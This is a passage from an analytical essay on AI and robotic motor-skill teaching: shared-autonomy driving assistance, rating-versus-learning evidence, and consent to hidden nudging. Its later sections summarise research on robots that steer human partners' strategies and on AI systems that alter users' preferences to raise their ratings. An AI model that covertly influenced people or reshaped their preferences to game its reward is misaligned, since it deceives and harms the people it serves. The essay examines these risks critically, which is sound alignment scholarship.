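| No help | 43.5 | 68.0 | 24.6 |
| Full help throughout | 39.2 | 63.4 | 24.2 |
| Fading help | 49.6 | 86.8 | 37.2 |

The fading group had significantly higher final scores than the drivers who had full help and those who practised alone, and it completed every test lap. It also had the highest starting score, though not significantly so. Shen and colleagues compared final scores, which gives the fading group a 19-point advantage over practising alone. Comparing improvement instead accounts for the different starting scores and gives an advantage of about 13 points, which is still large. Full help was no better than practising alone, even though drivers with full help scored around 95 by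 the end of their training.

In the abstract of their 2026 paper, Srivastava and colleagues describe their experiments as the first human studies of "a planner incorporating learning-compatible shared autonomy". That may well be true, since the Michigan program plans the car's path without considering what the driver would learn from it. In the discussion, they call the experiments the first human results for learning-compatible shared autonomy in general, which is wrong. Shen and colleagues ran their experiment in early 2024 and published it eight months before the Stanford paper, which does not cite it. In 2010, *A robotic wheelchair trainer* reported that guidance through a joystick helped children learn to steer a real wheelchair. Srivastava and colleagues do not claim to be first in the abstract they published with the ICML 2026 conference.

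A bigger problem is that the lab did not compare Proximal State Nudging with help that fades from lap to lap. In its tests on people, it compared the method only with practice alone and with blended control fixed at α = 0.8. After the Michigan result, constant strong help looks like a weak baseline. In the lab's own simulation, too, raising α above 0.1 made the simulated students worse at landing alone and no better at landing with help. If fading help teaches as well as Proximal State Nudging, there is little reason to estimate learnability.

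Comparing the two papers' results cannot answer this question, because the Michigan drivers controlled only the steering, felt the corrections through the wheel and had far more practice. Shen and colleagues gradually reduced their help over 25 laps, while the Stanford drivers had two practice laps in racing and four attempts in parking. A direct test would need longer training than the lab has used so far.

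## Judging the influence on the learner

A teaching system is meant to change a person, so a better score on a solo test is not enough to show that the system is good. The learner may have disliked the practice, or learned a way of driving that does not suit her. She may not have known that the program was deliberately steering her. Someone could also use the same methods to teach her things that don't benefit her.

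### Approval and learning

A learner's rating of a lesson may not reflect how much it helped. In the 2022 study, Srivastava and colleagues had people rate how helpful their practice sessions were from 1 to 7. In handwriting, people with individualised drills gave significantly higher ratings than people with random drills or separate skills. In parking, people who practised separate skills gave significantly higher ratings than people with individualised drills. Yet in the parking test afterwards, learners who had practised individualised drills tried reversing into the space about twice as often as the others (53 per cent against 27 per cent), and the expert also reversed in those scenarios.

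In a 2025 essay for the Stanford AI Lab blog, Srivastava and Rose Wang, another Stanford computer scientist, take the parking result as evidence that preference is "a poor proxy for learning gain". They argue that students need productive struggle, the effort of working through a problem with no obvious solution, but that people often overestimate what they understand and prefer whatever spares them that effort. They also cite a study in which people answered college chemistry questions with the help of different language models. The models that people rated as helpful did not always lead to more correct answers, apparently because people trusted confident wording.

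The essay makes the parking result sound firmer than it was. It reports that participants found reversing "uncomfortable and frustrating", but the 2022 paper offered frustration as only one possible explanation, alongside a preference for shorter sequences. The essay also credits the individualised drills with better performance, but their advantage over separate skills was only marginal. If that advantage was due to chance, the learners' ratings were not mistaken. Each person rated only the practice they had received, and the printed instructions for the parking drills said "These drills are hard", which may have affected the ratings. A lesson can evidently teach a useful move and still get low ratings, but a low rating is not a sign of learning, since in handwriting, ratings and learning went in the same direction.

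The ratings from the Z-COACH study are harder to interpret. Srivastava and colleagues asked drivers to rate the strong help on their early assisted laps and the later coaching, in which they worked one control on their own. The drivers found the coaching significantly more challenging, but their ratings of helpfulness did not differ significantly. One driver who had practised steering did not feel any better while practising, but wrote of the test laps afterwards, "I swear I had improved my steering". The researchers wonder whether effective coaching also feels helpful at the time. Their survey cannot show this, because the drivers filled it in after the final laps, when they already had some idea of how they had done.

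Approval can also depend on the wording of a program's advice. To evaluate CORGI, the lab's model for written corrections, Srivastava and colleagues showed people a learner's attempt and an expert's, and asked which of three corrections would help the learner most. For parking, people picked CORGI's corrections significantly more often than corrections other people had written for the same attempts. For one attempt, they passed over the human correction "right hand down, route south"; CORGI's correction was "glide gracefully to the left". The two seem to give opposite directions, but CORGI's is nicer to read.

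A program that learned to maximise ratings could therefore do well by setting easy exercises and giving pleasant advice, so approval is a poor target for a teacher. But a designer who ignores approval can overrule the learner's objections and dismiss any complaint as productive struggle. A learner who dislikes a drill may be in pain, or may have correctly noticed that it isn't working. It would be better to choose exercises by their effect on unassisted performance, let the learner refuse any of them, and ask for her opinion again once she has seen her unassisted results.

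Srivastava and Wang suggest keeping a human teacher involved. Wang helped develop Tutor CoPilot, a language model that suggests hints and guiding questions to the tutor rather than the student, so the tutor can still decide when a particular student has struggled enough. In a randomised trial, students whose tutors had access to it were 4 percentage points more likely to pass their mathematics lesson tests.

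### Whose way of doing it?

The lab's teaching methods all use an expert as the standard, and the ethics statement in the 2022 paper lists several ways this can go wrong. A left-handed student learning from right-handed demonstrations is the easy case, because a teacher can ask which hand she uses. Srivastava and colleagues also mention differences that are harder to detect, such as arthritis or a preference for rotating a character slightly or drawing it with sharper corners. A few test attempts may not show whether an unusual stroke is a mistake, a preference or the result of a stiff wrist, so the program might treat any of them as a missing skill and set drills to correct it.

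The handwriting study largely avoided this problem. The researchers chose Balinese because the people who supplied the demonstrations wrote it more consistently than other scripts in the dataset. That was sensible for a first experiment, but the study therefore does not show how well the method works when good writers differ.

A movement that is easy for an expert might also be dangerous for a learner who has not yet built up the technique. Srivastava and colleagues propose teaching skills in an order that takes account of what each one requires, and building in physical limits such as how far a wrist can turn. They also suggest taking demonstrations from intermediate learners, whose movements may be easier to copy. If that worked, learners would do best to imitate someone slightly more skilled than themselves, and the gap between a learner and an expert would be a poor guide to what the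 learner should practise next.

Sometimes the learner should use a different method from the expert's. To choose one sensibly, she has to know what each part of the task is for, such as why a driver turns before entering a parking space. Practicing the turn in a drill doesn't teach her the reason for it. The researchers hope that written or spoken explanations could, but a score based on similarity to the expert would still count a sensible departure as an error.

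In the 2026 racing study, students were told to improve their lap times. Proximal State Nudging brought their driving closer to the expert's, but practising alone improved their lap times more. There are good reasons to prefer the expert's smoother style, but a teacher who wants students to learn it should tell them before they start.

### What the learner knows

In their 2026 paper, Srivastava and colleagues warn that operators may be unable to tell their own inputs from the program's corrections. Proximal State Nudging also influences where the car goes, which the driver may not notice either. At a tight turn near the end of the racetrack, the lab's estimates would lead the program to nudge a slower student wide and direct a faster one towards the stretch after the apex, the innermost point of the turn. A driver who ends up wide may blame her own steering when the program put her there,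 which is as misleading as taking credit for the program's correction.

The paper reports that an ethics board approved the study, and it gives the driving instructions. It does not describe what the researchers told the 60 participants about the nudging, though they may have explained it fully. What the participants were told matters for ethics. It also matters for interpreting the results, because a driver who knows that a program is moving the car may draw different lessons from where the car ends up.

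The lab's earlier papers give more detail about what learners were told. In the 2022 parking study, participants were told that the computer knew how to park and would provide demonstrations and practice to help them improve. The instructions, as printed, do not mention that the program might choose drills based on a person's own mistakes. In the Z-COACH study, drivers heard which skill to practise and saw information about their control inputs on a sidebar. They also knew that any mistake with the control they were practising was their own, and the final survey referred to the "assistance" they had received. The coached drivers still improved more than those who practised alone, which suggests that a program can tell learners a good deal about its help and still teach them effectively.

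To give informed consent to Proximal State Nudging, a driver would need to know that the program may take her away from the best line to where it predicts she will learn more, not just that the car will help her. She would also need to know that it reduces its help where she is likely to do much worse without it, and to have any sudden change of control explained. In the Z-COACH study, the program returned full control to the driver if the car went too far off the track. In a real car, this would alarm a driver who did not know the rule. She should also know how to switch the help off, what the system records and who can see the data.

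Being open about the program's influence does not require warning the driver before every nudge, which could distract her at speed. A small gauge could show how much of the steering came from the program, and a replay after the lap could mark where it had nudged her. Neither racing study compared drivers who knew how the help worked with drivers who did not, so there is no evidence that this openness would make the teaching less effective.

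### Teaching towards another goal

Whoever supplies CORGI's expert trajectory decides what the learner is working towards. Srivastava and colleagues warn that a malicious user could run CORGI repeatedly to guide a student into movements that harm her body. Each correction might look harmless, such as advice to bend a little further than last time. They suggest checking whether the expert trajectory is plausible and safe for a human. The check would have to consider the particular learner, because a movement that is safe for a gymnast may injure someone with a bad back. CORGI is probably too weak a teacher to do much harm, but a better system with the same design would be riskier.

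Sadigh has also worked on robots that influence people for reasons other than teaching them. The abstract of her talk in Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Dorsa Sadigh* (2021) describes learning compact representations of a partner's strategy, and ends with how to use such representations "for influencing humans". Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, set out a method of this kind, called LILI. It is for a robot that meets the same partner repeatedly, while the partner changes strategy between meetings. A neural network uses the record of the last meeting to predict the partner's next strategy, which it represents as a short list of numbers. The robot then learns to maximise its own reward over all the meetings:

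total = sum over meetings i of γ^i × robot's reward in meeting i

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later meetings less weight. The robot's behaviour in one meeting affects what the partner does in the next, so the robot can increase the sum by accepting a lower reward now to change the partner's strategy. The sum includes the partner's interests only if the designer puts them into the robot's reward.

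Xie and colleagues tested LILI on air hockey between two robot arms. One arm shot the puck and the other tried to block it. The shooter always aimed away from where the blocker had last blocked, and the blocker received a bonus for blocks on the left. When the blocker considered only the current shot, the shooter aimed left, middle and right equally often. With LILI, the blocker got the shooter to aim left 41 per cent of the time. The maximum possible was about half, because the shooter never aimed at the same place twice in a row.

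The shooter in this experiment was a robot following a simple rule. Xie and colleagues had hoped to test LILI against people, but it had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which failed when people shot imperfectly. The one human expert in the study played against a version without the influence objective. The results therefore show what kind of behaviour the objective encourages, but not that the objective would work on a person.

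*Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (2021) adds a reward for keeping the partner's strategy stable, because a stable partner is easier to plan for. A teacher, however, succeeds only if the learner changes.

Robots of this kind also tend to lose their influence over people who learn what to expect. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) reports user studies in which existing methods worked for a few interactions and then failed as people adapted. *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022) found that robots keep their influence longer when they deliberately make their actions harder to anticipate, which gives designers a reason to make robots unpredictable. A driving lesson, by contrast, should still work after the driver has figured out what the program is doing, and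 if it doesn't, that is a good reason to be suspicious of it.

A system may also change what a person wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies AI systems that can alter the preferences by which people judge them. In one example, a system can show a man called Bob material that turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the material at −100 the first time, but once he believes the theories he rates each further showing at +100, so three showings total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings he gives at the time will therefore convert him, although he would have objected at the start.

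Motor teaching avoids this problem if the program's reward comes from a test in which the learner parks the van alone, because making her easier to please does not help her park. The problem returns if designers train the program on helpfulness ratings, because it could then raise its score by persuading her that easy practice is all she needs.

Holding the program to the learner's original goal is also a problem, because that goal may turn out to be wrong for the learner. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who longs to be a poet but would dislike being one. A system that served only his original ambition would keep encouraging him to write. Similarly, a student who asks for faster laps may decide after a few crashes that she would rather drive safely, so she has to be able to change the goal during training.

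Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for AI systems that influence people and find that all of them either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be much use. The most careful objective allows a system to act only if the person would prefer the result to inaction under every set of preferences she might come to have. They accept that influence can be the whole point of a system, such as an educational assistant. For a driving teacher, letting the learner practise alone is a reasonable equivalent of inaction. Proximal State Nudging would fail the most careful objective in the racing study, because a driver who cared only about lap time would have done better alone, although one who wanted to avoid collisions would have chosen the help. The sensible response is to ask the driver which she cares about.

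The lab's experiments do not quite show teaching towards a goal that the learner chose, because the researchers set the tasks. The crowdworkers in the 2022 study earned about 15 dollars an hour, and presumably few of them already wanted to learn Balinese handwriting, whereas someone who signs up for driving lessons has chosen to learn to drive.

Even for her, a solo test measures only the skill the designer chose to test. She could pass it and still have picked up a taste for speed that she takes onto public roads. To find out, researchers would have to compare her driving outside the simulator before and after the training.
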